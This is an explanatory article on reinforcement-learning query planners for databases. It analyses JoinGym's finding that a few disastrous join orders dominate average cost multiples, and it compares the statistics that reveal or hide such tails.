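# Heavy-tailed per-query performance in learned query planners and the case for risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

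## What does a query planner decide, and how can the decision be learned?

A database stores data in tables, and a query is a request for some of that data, usually written in SQL. The query specifies what the answer must contain but not how to compute it. The query planner, also called the query optimizer, chooses a plan, which is one way of executing the query. Every plan for a query returns the same answer, but a poor plan for a large query can run for days.

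Since about 2018, researchers have been training planners with reinforcement learning instead of writing all the rules by hand. A learned planner can be near-optimal on most queries but perform very poorly on average. If 99 plans out of 100 are optimal and the last has a million times the lowest possible cost, the average ratio of actual to best cost is about ten thousand. In *JoinGym*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained planners that matched or beat the one in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, but failed catastrophically on a small fraction of queries.

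### One film question, two join orders

Most research on the problem uses a 2013 copy of the Internet Movie Database. Leis, Radke and colleagues list its 21 tables in *Query Optimization Through the Looking Glass*, including one with 2.5 million titles and one with 36 million cast entries. A user might query it to find who appeared in films released in 2005 by German companies.

Answering it takes four tables: one each for companies, films and cast entries, and a link table that records which company made which film. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are 100 companies, 1,000 films, 1,000 links (one company per film) and 20,000 cast entries (20 per film).

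Two conditions in the question each apply to a single table. Such a condition is called a filter, and its selectivity is the share of rows that pass it. "German" keeps 5 of the 100 companies and "2005" keeps 50 of the 1,000 films, so both filters have a selectivity of 5 per cent.

The rest of the work is joining tables. A join pairs rows from two tables that have the same value in some column, for instance a company and a link with the same company number. The output is a new table, called an intermediate result if more joins follow, and the number of rows in it is its cardinality. Databases usually join two tables at a time, so four tables need three joins, and the planner has to choose their sequence, called the join order.

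Suppose the five German companies made 40 films, four of them in 2005. Here are two possible join orders.

| | Companies-first plan | Rows | Cast-first plan | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First join | German companies with links | 40 | cast with links | 20,000 |
| Second join | add the films of 2005 | 4 | add German companies | 800 |
| Third join | add cast | 80 | add the films of 2005 | 80 |
| Total | | 124 | | 20,880 |

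Both plans produce the same 80 rows. The companies-first plan removes the irrelevant films before joining the large cast table, while the cast-first plan includes the cast of all thousand films in its first join.

Adding up rows ignores factors such as the algorithm behind each join and the speed of the disk. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) quotes the usual defence, which comes from Guy Lohman, a veteran of query optimization at IBM. In Lohman's experience, the rest of the cost calculation adds an error of at most 30 per cent, whereas wrong cardinalities can add many orders of magnitude. That is one expert's judgement, but experimental evidence supports it. When Leis and colleagues replaced PostgreSQL's elaborate cost formulas with a very simple one that mostly counts rows, the plans were just as good, provided the data fitted in memory. With data on disk, row counts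 are less closely related to running time, and even exact counts predicted it only to within about a factor of ten on average.

### Plan shapes and the conventional planner

Both plans in the table are left-deep, meaning they start from one base table and add the others one at a time. A bushy plan may also join two intermediate results. For this query, it could join German companies with links (40 rows), separately join the 2005 films with cast (1,000 rows), and then join the two results, for a total of 1,120 rows. That plan is mediocre here, but for some queries the best plan is bushy.

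Any of n tables can come first in a left-deep plan, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on, which gives n! (n factorial) orders. That is 24 orders for four tables and 362,880 for nine. Allowing bushy plans multiplies the count by the number of possible tree shapes, which gives about 519 million plans for nine tables. More than half of the 3,300 film queries that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) put together in the preprint of *JoinGym* join at least nine tables, so nine is not an extreme case.

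Some of these orders contain a Cartesian product, a join with no matching condition, which pairs every row of one table with every row of the other. Companies and cast entries have no column in common, so joining the 5 German companies directly to the cast yields 100,000 rows. *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues) reports that virtually all planners exclude such orders. This rule occasionally excludes a good plan, because pairing two tiny tables before joining a huge one can reduce the total work. For example, pairing the 5 German companies with the 50 films of 2005 gives 250 rows, and a plan that starts this way totals 334, far below the cast-first plan, which contains no Cartesian product.

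A conventional planner cannot know these row counts before the query runs, so it estimates them. PostgreSQL keeps summaries of each column, drawn from a sample of the table. To estimate a join, it multiplies the row counts of the two inputs and divides by the number of distinct values in the join column (the larger number, if the two sides differ). For German companies and links, that gives 5 × 1,000 / 100 = 50 rows, while the actual count is 40. Adding the films of 2005 gives 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 rows, while the actual count is 4. The formula treats a company's nationality and a film's year as unrelated, but attributes like these are often correlated in real data, and the resulting errors compound from join to join.

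The planner uses the estimates to compute a cost for each candidate plan and searches for the one with the lowest cost. A common search method is dynamic programming, which finds the best way to join each pair of tables, then uses those answers to find the best way to join each set of three, and so on. The design is almost half a century old, and Tian (2025), in *Query Optimization in the Wild*, reports that most production databases still rely on it. Tian, who works at Microsoft, adds that in practice the goal has shifted from always finding the best plan to mainly avoiding very bad ones.

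### Join ordering as reinforcement learning

A basic conventional planner doesn't learn from the outcomes of its plans, so it can repeatedly pick the same bad plan for the same query. Marcus and Papaemmanouil (2018) made this criticism in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Join Order Enumeration*, which introduced one of the first learned alternatives.

In reinforcement learning an agent takes a series of actions, receives a number called the reward along the way, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more of it. Join ordering fits this scheme closely. Planning one query makes up an episode. The state is the partial plan, meaning the joins chosen so far, and an action is the choice of the next join. In JoinGym the reward for an action falls as the output of that join grows, and the episode ends when the plan includes every table. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the planner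 sees to its next choice. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

maximise E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ]

Here H is the number of actions in the episode, and E is the average over queries and any random choices the policy makes. Nothing else in JoinGym is random. The simulator looks up precomputed exact row counts, so a given plan for a given query always has the same cost. Once training has fixed a deterministic policy, only the query varies between episodes.

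The sum matters because the cheapest next join can lead into an expensive plan. Krishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Join Queries With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with tables of employees, positions and salaries. Joining positions to salaries costs 90 and joining employees to positions costs 100, so a greedy planner starts with positions and salaries. Finishing the plan then costs another 50, for a total of 140. Had it started with employees and positions, finishing would have cost only 10, for a total of 110. The remedy is to score each join by its own cost plus the lowest possible cost of everything after it:

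Q(state, join) = cost(join) + min Q(next state, next join)

The two opening joins have Q values of 140 and 110, and a planner that always takes the join with the lowest Q ends up with the best plan. Dynamic programming computes Q exactly, but its table of values becomes enormous as queries grow. Krishnan and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict Q from plans that had already been scored. Marcus and Papaemmanouil trained a network to choose joins directly. It outputs a probability for every possible join, and training raises the probability of choices that led to plans with low scores.

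The policy also needs the query as input, because the best join order depends on the filters. Leis and colleagues compared two film queries that differ only in the country of the production company. PostgreSQL chose the same plan for both. The plan's cost was 1.35 times that of the best plan for American companies and about three times that of the best plan for German companies.

JoinGym therefore supplies the query as a context, which stays fixed for the whole episode. The context is a query encoding, a vector with the selectivity of each filter and a mark for every column that the query joins on. It leaves out the contents of the tables, which partly determine the cost. Suppose that in the invented database another country also has five companies, but that these made 400 films, 20 of them in 2005. The encoding is identical to the one for Germany, so a policy that receives only the encoding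 can't tell the two queries apart. But the best plan for this country starts by joining the 2005 films to the links and produces 470 rows in total, while the plan that was best for Germany produces 820.

### The cost multiple

Total intermediate cardinalities are hard to compare across queries, because some queries need large intermediate results under any plan. Wang and colleagues therefore divide a plan's total, including the final join, by the lowest total possible for that query. They call this ratio the cumulative cost multiple, shortened here to "cost multiple". An optimal plan has a cost multiple of 1. In the German example, the lowest total is 124, so the companies-first plan scores 1, the bushy plan 1,120 / 124 ≈ 9, and the cast-first plan 20,880 / 124 ≈ 168. The worst order starts with the Cartesian product of companies and cast, then adds the films, and scores about 847.

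JoinGym's reward is nearly the same quantity in another form. Write B for the lowest possible total and c for the rows that one join produces. The reward for that join is

r = (B/H − min(c, 100B)) / 100B

In bushy planning, every action is a join. If no join exceeds the cap of 100B, the rewards in an episode add up to (1 − cost multiple) / 100, so maximising the expected return is equivalent to minimising the average cost multiple.

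The cap breaks this equivalence for the plans that matter most in the puzzle. It is there for numerical stability, because row counts can become extremely large. In the German example the cap is 12,400 rows, so the first join of the cast-first plan counts as 12,400 rows instead of 20,000, and the return is −1.06 instead of −1.67. The return would still have been −1.06 if that join had produced twenty million rows. The cost multiples that Wang and colleagues report have no such cap. Their planners were therefore trained on a measure that scores a disastrous join no worse than a very bad one, then evaluated on a measure that includes the full difference.

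### The first learned planners

Marcus and Papaemmanouil tested their system, ReJOIN, on the Join Order Benchmark, a set of 113 queries in 33 templates that Leis and colleagues had written for the film database. They trained ReJOIN on 103 of the queries and had it plan the other ten. By PostgreSQL's own estimates, the costs of ReJOIN's plans were 20 per cent below those of PostgreSQL's plans on average and 2 per cent above in the worst case. Ten queries are far too few to reveal a failure that affects one query in a hundred. ReJOIN's reward also barely separated bad plans from disastrous ones, because it was 1 divided by the cost of the finished plan, which is close to zero for both.

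Later the same year, Krishnan and colleagues' DQ learned from a conventional planner's cost formulas. *Neo* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2019), presented as the first planner learned from end to end, began by imitating PostgreSQL's plans and then learned from measured running times. *Balsa* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) learned without an expert planner's plans to imitate. It started on a simple cost model that adds up estimated row counts, then learned from real executions, with safeguards against slow plans. The head start was justified, because among six agents that began from random settings, the median agent's plans for 94 benchmark queries took 45 times as long to run as PostgreSQL's.

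Industry has been slow to adopt learned planners. Tian gives several reasons, including the cost of training, the difficulty of explaining what a model did, and the risk that a model trained on past queries will cause slowdowns when the workload changes. Marcus and colleagues, who designed Neo, had already noticed that a planner, unlike a program that plays Go, has no single obvious goal. It could optimise for average or for worst-case running time, and they left that choice to the user.

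## What did the JoinGym benchmark find across thousands of queries?

Until 2023, researchers usually tested learned planners on the 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark. Wang and colleagues objected that the set is small and that queries from the same template tend to have similar best plans, so a planner can do well by repeating whatever worked for a similar query. The 3,300 queries in JoinGym are enough to show failures that affect one query in a hundred.

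### The queries and the simulator

The queries come from the 33 templates of the Join Order Benchmark, 100 from each. A template fixes which tables to join and on which columns. For each query, Wang and colleagues chose with even odds whether to filter on each column that people plausibly search on. For each chosen column, they drew between one and five values at random from a list of common ones compiled with ChatGPT. One template joins five tables to find production notes, film titles and release years, and in one of its queries the only filter keeps production companies and special effects companies. Because the filters vary, two queries from one template can need very different join orders.

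The simulator can evaluate every plan for a query without executing them all, because an intermediate result contains the same rows whatever the order of the joins that produced it. A query over nine tables has 362,880 left-deep orders but at most 502 different combinations of two or more tables, so 502 row counts are enough to evaluate every plan, including the bushy ones. Wang and colleagues computed the counts with MonetDB, another database system, which took weeks on hundreds of processors. With the counts stored, an ordinary laptop can simulate thousands of queries a second.

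The team used 60 queries from each template for training, 20 for validation (choosing between settings) and 20 for the final test, for totals of 1,980, 660 and 660. Every test query has the same joins as 60 training queries but different filters. The test therefore measures how well a planner handles new filters. Queries from an unfamiliar template could well be harder.

### Five general-purpose algorithms

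None of the algorithms was specific to databases. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to predict the Q value of each possible next join, measured here in rewards instead of costs, and picks the join with the highest prediction. Some predictions are too high by chance, and picking the highest tends to select those, so the estimates drift upwards. Double DQN reduces this drift by using one network to choose the join and another to estimate its value.

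TD3, SAC and PPO each train an actor, which chooses the joins, and a critic, which predicts how well those choices will turn out. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) has two critics and uses the lower prediction. SAC (soft actor-critic) gives the actor a bonus for varied choices so that it keeps exploring. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far the actor can change in one update and learns only from plans that the current actor produced.

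The other four also learn from older experience, which they keep in a replay buffer. Wang and colleagues ran each of them in two versions, one that samples from the buffer at random and one that uses prioritised replay, which more often samples the joins whose outcomes the network predicted worst. With PPO, that makes nine variants.

Each variant trained for a million steps, where a step is one decision in building a plan. If an average query takes nine steps, that is about 56 plans per training query. The results are averages over ten planners trained separately with different random seeds.

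### The results on 660 unseen queries

The table gives the cost multiples for left-deep plans without Cartesian products. The p90 is the value that 90 per cent of queries do not exceed, and p95 and p99 are defined the same way. The standard error indicates how much the mean would vary by chance if someone repeated the ten runs.

| Algorithm | Mean | Standard error | p90 | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
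| DQN | 290,000 | 230,000 | 28 | 700 | 310,000 |
| DQN, prioritised | 170,000 | 88,000 | 30 | 620 | 460,000 |
| Double DQN | 110,000 | 62,000 | 34 | 830 | 450,000 |
| Double DQN, prioritised | 450,000 | 200,000 | 34 | 1,300 | 570,000 |
| TD3 | 19,000 | 3,700 | 22 | 520 | 300,000 |
| TD3, prioritised | 18,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 540 | 330,000 |
| SAC | 470,000 | 190,000 | 39 | 1,700 | 430,000 |
| SAC, prioritised | 250,000 | 110,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 370,000 |
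| PPO | 46,000 | 26,000 | 19 | 550 | 310,000 |

TD3 with prioritised replay has the lowest mean, about 18,000. Of its plans, 90 per cent cost at most 20 times the optimum, and 95 per cent cost at most 540 times. The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning rare values are large enough to dominate the mean.

A short calculation shows how completely they dominate it here. Suppose that every query in the best 90 per cent had a cost multiple of 20, and every query in the next 5 per cent a multiple of 540. That is the worst case these quantiles allow. Together, those queries would add

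0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 540 = 18 + 27 = 45

to the mean. The other 17,955 or more must come from the worst 5 per cent, which is 33 queries out of 660. These 33 queries supply over 99.7 per cent of the mean, and their own average cost multiple is about 360,000. The conclusion hardly depends on how precise the mean is. If the true mean were 10,000, two standard errors lower, the share would still be above 99.5 per cent.

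Perfect plans for the 627 queries outside the worst 5 per cent would lower the mean of 18,000 by less than 45. The 26 or so queries between p95 and p99 contribute at most 0.04 × 330,000 = 13,200 to that mean, so the worst six or seven queries account for at least a quarter of it.

The nine variants perform fairly similarly up to p99. Their p90 values range from 19 to 39 and their p99 values from 300,000 to 570,000, about a factor of two in each case. Their means differ by a factor of 26, mostly because of the worst 1 per cent of queries. PPO nearly matches TD3 with prioritised replay at all three quantiles, but its mean is two and a half times as high. SAC without prioritised replay has a mean above its own p99, so its worst 1 per cent of queries must have an average cost multiple of at least 45 million.

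Validation results predicted these differences poorly. Double DQN with prioritised replay had the lowest validation mean of the nine, 9,200, but the second-highest test mean. Someone choosing a planner for a real database wouldn't have the test results needed to identify TD3 as the best.

Results for bushy plans, each measured against the best bushy plan, followed the same pattern. TD3 with prioritised replay again had the lowest mean, at 34,000. Its p90 was 40, its p95 was 1,300 and its p99 was 460,000.

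### Allowing Cartesian products

JoinGym did not let the planner use Cartesian products in any of those runs. When Wang and colleagues allowed them, most results became far worse. For left-deep plans, TD3 with prioritised replay had a p90 of 100, a p99 of 7.6 million and a mean of 1.7 × 10²⁵. For bushy plans, the nine means ranged from 3.6 × 10¹⁹ to 4.1 × 10⁵¹.

Numbers this large are possible because each additional Cartesian product multiplies the row count. A database that produced a billion rows a second would need more than 500 million years to produce 1.7 × 10²⁵ rows, so only a simulator can score such a plan.

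The standard error of that mean is also 1.7 × 10²⁵. With ten runs and no negative values, the mean and standard error can be equal only if one run accounts for nearly all of the sum. The mean therefore reflects the result of one trained planner out of ten, and possibly of a single query.

Allowing Cartesian products hurt some planners less than others. SAC's left-deep plans had a p90 of 28, a p95 of 1,100 and a p99 of 380,000, all slightly lower than without Cartesian products, and a mean of 560,000. In bushy planning, however, bad plans were no longer rare. The lowest p90 among the nine variants was 280, for PPO, and DQN's was 160,000.

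### Comparison with planners that do not learn from rewards

A mean of 18,000 is less alarming next to the result for a simple conventional method that Wang and colleagues compared with their policies in 2023. That method's mean cost multiple on the test queries was 2.5 × 10⁴⁵. It calculates the share of row pairs that match in each join, averages that share over the training queries, and uses the averages to estimate the size of every intermediate result. It then finds the bushy plan with the lowest estimated cost.

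Wang and colleagues describe this as many orders of magnitude worse than the learned policies. That holds for the best of them, but DQN's bushy plans with Cartesian products averaged 2.4 × 10⁴⁶. The method is also a weak baseline, because one average per join can't reflect how a particular query's filters change the share of matching rows. Its results still show that a planner can have an enormous tail without reinforcement learning.

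PostgreSQL is a much stronger baseline, and the best learned policies matched or beat it. In the version published in 2024, Wang and colleagues report that learned policies can produce plans with lower cardinalities than PostgreSQL's but still fail to generalise on 10 per cent of queries.

Without Cartesian products, the lowest p90 was 19 for left-deep plans and 25 for bushy ones, so even the best variants chose plans costing roughly twenty times the optimum or more on one query in ten. A plan that costs 30 times the optimum is bad, but "catastrophically", which Wang and colleagues also use, better describes the worst few per cent of queries. A planner can be competitive with PostgreSQL on most queries and still do far worse on those few.

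### Learning from recorded plans

Wang and colleagues also tried offline reinforcement learning, in which the planner learns from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try out new joins. This is attractive for databases because a bad experiment on a live system wastes time.

The experiment used the 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark and left-deep plans without Cartesian products. The records came from 1,000 planning episodes with each of twelve conventional search methods, which had access to exact row counts. Records from a working database would probably contain worse plans, because its planner has only estimates.

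Besides DQN and Double DQN, the team tested three methods that stay close to the records in different ways. Behaviour cloning (BC) simply imitates the recorded choices. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only joins that resemble recorded ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the predicted value of joins that the records lack, so that the planner doesn't overrate something it has never seen. These were the cost multiples on the test queries:

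| Algorithm | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.2 | 1.9 million |
| CQL | 76 | 3.9 trillion |
| Double DQN | 1,470 | 33 billion |
| BCQ | 9,908 | 26 trillion |
| BC | 80,000 | 7.3 trillion |

DQN's typical plan was good, at about three times the optimum, but at least one of its plans must have been worse by a factor of a million or more. Wang and colleagues take the large standard deviations as a sign of heavy tails over queries, which they write "motivates applying risk-sensitive RL methods to JoinGym" in future work. A single enormous value can produce a standard deviation this large, so the quantiles from the 660 test queries are much better evidence of a heavy tail.

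The DQN result is hard to interpret because the training, validation and test sets may have shared queries. The median was 3.22 on the training queries, 3.21 on the validation queries and 3.19 on the test queries, with standard deviations of 1.9 million, 2.0 million and 1.9 million. Three separate sets drawn from only 113 queries would be unlikely to have such similar extremes. If the sets did overlap, the test median is not evidence of how DQN performs on new queries.

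Wang and colleagues also say DQN did better offline than online. But they reported averages for the online experiment on these queries, and DQN's test average for left-deep plans was 55. The offline average must have been far higher, given the standard deviation.

### The step from heavy tails to risk-sensitive learning

The case for risk-sensitive training developed over three versions of the paper. The July 2023 version focused on generalisation, since some algorithms were nearly optimal on the training queries but orders of magnitude worse on the test queries. Wang and colleagues had looked only at averages, and they noted under future research that practitioners may care more about a quantile or about conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes. They therefore suggested risk-sensitive methods, which optimise a quantity that depends on the spread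 or the tail of outcomes as well as on the average. In an appendix, they proposed that such methods "may have better outcomes than traditional RL methods".

The evidence for a tail was still thin at that point. The July experiments used only 20 of the 100 queries per template, leaving 66 for the test. A random sample of 66 queries has about an even chance of containing none from the worst 1 per cent. For left-deep plans without Cartesian products, the July test means ranged from 62 to 7,700.

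The October 2023 version used a test set ten times as large as the July version's, and the means in the same setting ranged from 18,000 to 470,000. The reporting also changed, from the results of the policy that did best in validation to averages over ten runs. The October version added p95 and p99, which give the clearest evidence of the tail, and it repeated the inference from large standard deviations unchanged.

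In the 2024 version, Wang and colleagues give the failures more prominence, citing them in the abstract as a reason for research on "generalization and safety". They name three difficulties that are rare in games and simulated robotics: long-tailed returns, generalisation across combinatorial problems, and an encoding that omits part of what determines the cost. They still recommend risk-sensitive learning in the appendix on recorded plans.

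*JoinGym* recommends risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, which its team already knew well. Kaiwen Wang, one of the two joint first authors, works on the theory of such methods and published algorithms for CVaR in 2023 with Nathan Kallus and Wen Sun, both also *JoinGym* authors. The experiments establish that per-query performance is heavy-tailed, but the team did not test any risk-sensitive method on the benchmark. The released code provides only DQN, PPO, SAC and TD3.

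The heavy tail doesn't by itself show that ordinary reinforcement learning neglects the worst queries because it optimises the average. In JoinGym, the worst 5 per cent of queries account for nearly all of the average cost multiple, so an algorithm that really minimised that average would have to concentrate on them. The planners were also never trained on the uncapped average, because their reward was capped.

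### Row counts, running times and real workloads

All of these figures are row counts, but users care about running time. Wang and colleagues give several reasons for using row counts instead, besides Lohman's remark about cardinalities. Other researchers judge join-ordering methods by the same measure, and much database research aims to estimate the size of intermediate results or keep them small. Row counts, unlike running times, are also the same on every machine and database system, so the team could compute them once for everyone.

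These are good reasons for using row counts to compare two plans for the same query, but row counts are a weaker guide to how much harm a bad plan does. The cost multiple is a ratio, so it becomes large whenever the best plan has a very low cost. In the German film example, the worst order has a cost multiple of 847 but produces only about 105,000 rows, which a modern database can handle in well under a second.

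The results tables also report the tail only as a ratio to the best plan, so they don't show how many rows a bad plan produces. At TD3's p99, a cost multiple of 330,000 means 41 million rows if the best plan produces 124 rows, and 330 billion if the best plan produces a million. The first query might finish in seconds and the second could run for hours, but both count equally in the mean. Even row counts can understate the harm, because an intermediate result that no longer fits in memory slows a query down by more than its size suggests.

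The database also has the same contents during training and testing, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. In a live database, new rows keep arriving, so the relation a planner has learned between filters and row counts gradually goes out of date. The planner could therefore have a heavier tail months after training than it had in the test.

Randomly chosen filters also don't show how often people would run the disastrous queries. Each of the 660 test queries counts once, but real users repeat some searches thousands of times and never make others. If the 33 worst queries are odd combinations that hardly anyone would search for, they would make up much less than one in twenty of the queries on a live system. If a popular page depends on one of them, the system would run it all day.

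## Which statistics reveal a few disastrous queries, and what does each one hide?

How two planners compare can depend heavily on the choice of statistic. Consider two hypothetical planners that plan the same 100 queries. Planner A has a cost multiple of 1.2 on 99 of them and 100,000 on the last one. Planner B has a cost multiple of about 1,001 on every query.

| Statistic | Planner A | Planner B |
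|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Median | 1.2 | 1,001 |
| Geometric mean | 1.34 | 1,001 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.2 | 1,001 |
| p95 | 1.2 | 1,001 |
| p99 | 1.2 | 1,001 |
| Standard deviation | 10,000 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 20,001 | 1,001 |
| Maximum | 100,000 | 1,001 |

Most users would prefer planner A, which is nearly optimal on 99 of the 100 queries. The database's operator still needs to know about the remaining query, but the median, the geometric mean, the interquartile mean and both quantiles show little or no sign of it. The median would still be 1.2 if 49 of the 100 plans were disastrous. The disastrous plan does raise the mean, but a hundred bad plans could produce the same mean as one terrible plan.

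### Geometric means and total times

The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm. For planner A,

(99 × ln 1.2 + ln 100,000) / 100 = (18.05 + 11.51) / 100 ≈ 0.296

and e^0.296 ≈ 1.34. Taking logarithms shrinks the disaster, and averaging over 100 queries dilutes what remains. If the worst plan became a thousand times worse, with a cost multiple of 100 million, the geometric mean would rise only to 1.44.

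The geometric mean is still useful for ratios. If one query takes twice as long as before and another takes half as long, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1. Their ordinary mean is 1.25, which would make queries look slower overall.

The other common summary is the total running time of all the queries, which mostly reflects the longest ones. Suppose a workload has one query of 600 seconds and 99 queries of one second each, for a total of 699 seconds. A new planner cuts the long query to 300 seconds but makes one of the short ones take 60. The total falls to 300 + 98 + 60 = 458 seconds, an improvement of 34 per cent. The geometric mean of the 100 ratios of new to old running time is (0.5 × 60)^(1/100) ≈ 1.035, so by this measure the new planner is slightly worse. Neither summary reveals that one query is now 60 times slower.

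Such disagreements are common in published results. *Delta* (2025) and *FOSS* (2023) each present a learned planner and compare it with earlier ones on both measures. In the table below, a value under 1 means faster than PostgreSQL. Bao and HybridQO are learned systems that steer PostgreSQL's own planner with hints. TPC-DS is a standard benchmark with generated data, and Stack uses data from question-and-answer websites.

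| Planner and test queries | Reported in | Ratio of total times | Geometric mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balsa, Join Order Benchmark | *FOSS* | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| Bao, Join Order Benchmark | *Delta* | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| Balsa, TPC-DS | *Delta* | 3.16 | 1.25 |
| HybridQO, Stack | *FOSS* | 1.57 | 0.97 |

On the Join Order Benchmark, the total looks excellent but the geometric mean ratio is poor, because savings on long queries outweighed slowdowns on others. On TPC-DS and Stack, the total looks worse than the geometric mean, as it would if a few plans were very slow. For HybridQO, planning time may explain part of the gap, because *FOSS* includes it in the total but not in the geometric mean.

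Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *RELOAD*, warn that totals can obscure severe slowdowns on individual queries, and compare queries one at a time instead. They run the conventional planner's plan for each query ten times and allow a tolerance of two standard deviations, so ordinary variation in running time doesn't count as a slowdown. A count of slower queries is harder to distort than a total, but it counts a plan that is 60 times slower the same as one that is 20 per cent slower. Publishing the largest few slowdown ratios next to the count would show this difference.

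### What the mean and standard deviation imply together

Many papers report only a mean with a standard deviation or a standard error. Even these can show that a single value dominates. Suppose that one of n costs, X, is so large that the others hardly count. The squared distances from the mean then add up to about X²(1 − 1/n), and dividing by n − 1 gives a variance of X²/n. So

mean ≈ X / n

standard deviation ≈ X / √n = √n × mean

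standard error = standard deviation / √n ≈ X / n = mean

Planner A fits this pattern, since its standard deviation is about √100 = 10 times its mean.

The reasoning also works in reverse, as long as no value is negative. If the standard error is k times the mean, the largest value supplies at least a share of

1/n + k² (1 − 1/n)

of the total. This expression equals the sum of the squared shares, which can't exceed the largest share. When k is 1, the bound is 1, so a single value supplies everything.

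TD3's mean of 1.7 × 10²⁵ in JoinGym was one such case. Wang and colleagues report another for DQN on bushy plans with Cartesian products, where the mean and standard error on the training queries are both 2 × 10⁴⁵. For left-deep plans without Cartesian products, DQN's test mean was 290,000 with a standard error of 230,000. That makes k about 0.8, so one of the ten runs must have supplied at least roughly two thirds of the total. TD3 with prioritised replay had a mean of 18,000 and a standard error of 4,000, which implies only that the largest run supplied at least 14 per cent, so there is no sign that one run dominates.

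All ten runs used the same 660 test queries, so a small standard error shows only that retraining the planner would give a similar mean on those queries. Someone choosing a planner also wants to know how much the mean would change with 660 different queries. A standard error computed over queries would estimate that better, though it too can be badly wrong if the sample contains no disastrous queries.

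A standard deviation also sets a minimum for the range, the gap between the largest and smallest value. No value is further than half the range from the range's midpoint, and the standard deviation can't be larger than the typical distance from that midpoint, so the range must be at least about twice the standard deviation. In the experiment with recorded plans, DQN's standard deviation was 1.9 million, so its worst plan cost at least about 3.8 million times the optimum.

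If the mean is available too, the bound can be much tighter. Let M be the largest cost multiple and s the standard deviation, computed by dividing by n. Every cost multiple x lies between 1 and M, so (M − x)(x − 1) is never negative. Averaging that product over all queries and rearranging gives

M ≥ mean + s² / (mean − 1)

For planner A, s is 9,950, so the bound is 1,001 + 9,950² / 1,000 ≈ 100,000, which equals the disastrous plan's value. The range rule alone gives only about 20,000.

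A standard deviation on its own doesn't show how many queries failed. A planner with 50 optimal plans and 50 plans at 20,000 also has a standard deviation of about 10,000. Its mean is about 10,000 too, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 1 instead of 10.

### Quantiles, CVaR and trimmed means

Quantiles are much more stable than means because they depend on the rank of a value and not on its size, but for the same reason they don't show how bad the plans beyond them are. Planner A's p99 is 1.2 because 99 per cent of its queries are at or below that value. With two disastrous plans instead of one, the p99 would jump to 100,000. At this sample size, the p99 also depends on how it is calculated. Many programs interpolate between neighbouring values, and the usual formula would put planner A's p99 at about 1,001, a cost multiple that none of its plans has.

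CVaR at 5% uses the sizes of the worst values. With 100 queries it is the average of the worst five, which for planner A is (4 × 1.2 + 100,000) / 5 ≈ 20,001. An equivalent formula starts from the p95, written q, and adds the average excess over it:

CVaR = q + E[max(x − q, 0)] / 0.05

When 5 per cent of the queries is not a whole number, the calculation counts only part of the last query. The Join Order Benchmark has 113 queries, and 5 per cent of that is 5.65, so the calculation counts the worst five in full and the sixth-worst at 65 per cent weight.

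The mean is 0.05 times this CVaR plus 0.95 times the average of the other queries. If the worst 5 per cent supply almost the whole mean, as they do in JoinGym, CVaR is close to 20 times the mean and ranks the planners in the same order. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove an exact version of this, in which CVaR changes in step with the mean when failures are rarer than the chosen tail level and every other run gets the top score. CVaR therefore adds information to the mean when planners differ in how concentrated their costs are, as A and B do, but adds very little when disasters dominate both planners' means.

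CVaR is also hard to estimate. With 660 test queries, it is an average of 33 values, and if one of those is far larger than the rest, the estimate is as unstable as the mean.

Reinforcement learning researchers often discard extreme results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal and colleagues, recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes sense for a set of video games, where an enormous score in one game can hide mediocre play in the others. For query planning, it removes the evidence of disastrous plans. Planner A could have 25 disastrous plans out of 100 and still have an interquartile mean of 1.2.

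### Plotting the whole distribution

A complementary distribution plot removes the need to choose a single statistic. Its vertical axis gives the share of queries whose cost multiple exceeds the value x on the horizontal axis. Planner B's curve stays at 100 per cent until 1,001, then drops to zero. Planner A's curve drops to 1 per cent at 1.2 and, because of the disastrous query, stays there until it drops to zero at 100,000.

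Reinforcement learning already has nearly the same plot, called the performance profile, which shows the share of tasks that reach each score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it. On a linear vertical axis, 1 per cent is almost indistinguishable from zero. Nair, Wierman and Zwart show in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that a logarithmic scale makes the difference between two tails obvious. Cost multiples that run from 1 to millions need a logarithmic horizontal axis too.

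Wang and colleagues include such plots for their best planners and conclude that the distributions are long-tailed. The earlier results table gives a rough idea of the shape for TD3 with prioritised replay, whose cost multiple was 20 at p90, 540 at p95 and 330,000 at p99. From p90 to p95, the share of queries above the threshold halves while the cost multiple grows 27-fold. From p95 to p99, the share falls by a factor of five while the cost multiple grows about 600-fold. On log-log axes, the two segments have similar slopes, about −0.21 and −0.25.

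A straight line on such a plot indicates a power law, a distribution in which the share above x is proportional to x^(−k). *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) reports that k typically lies between 1 and 2. Here k would be about 0.25, and a power law has an infinite mean when k is 1 or less.

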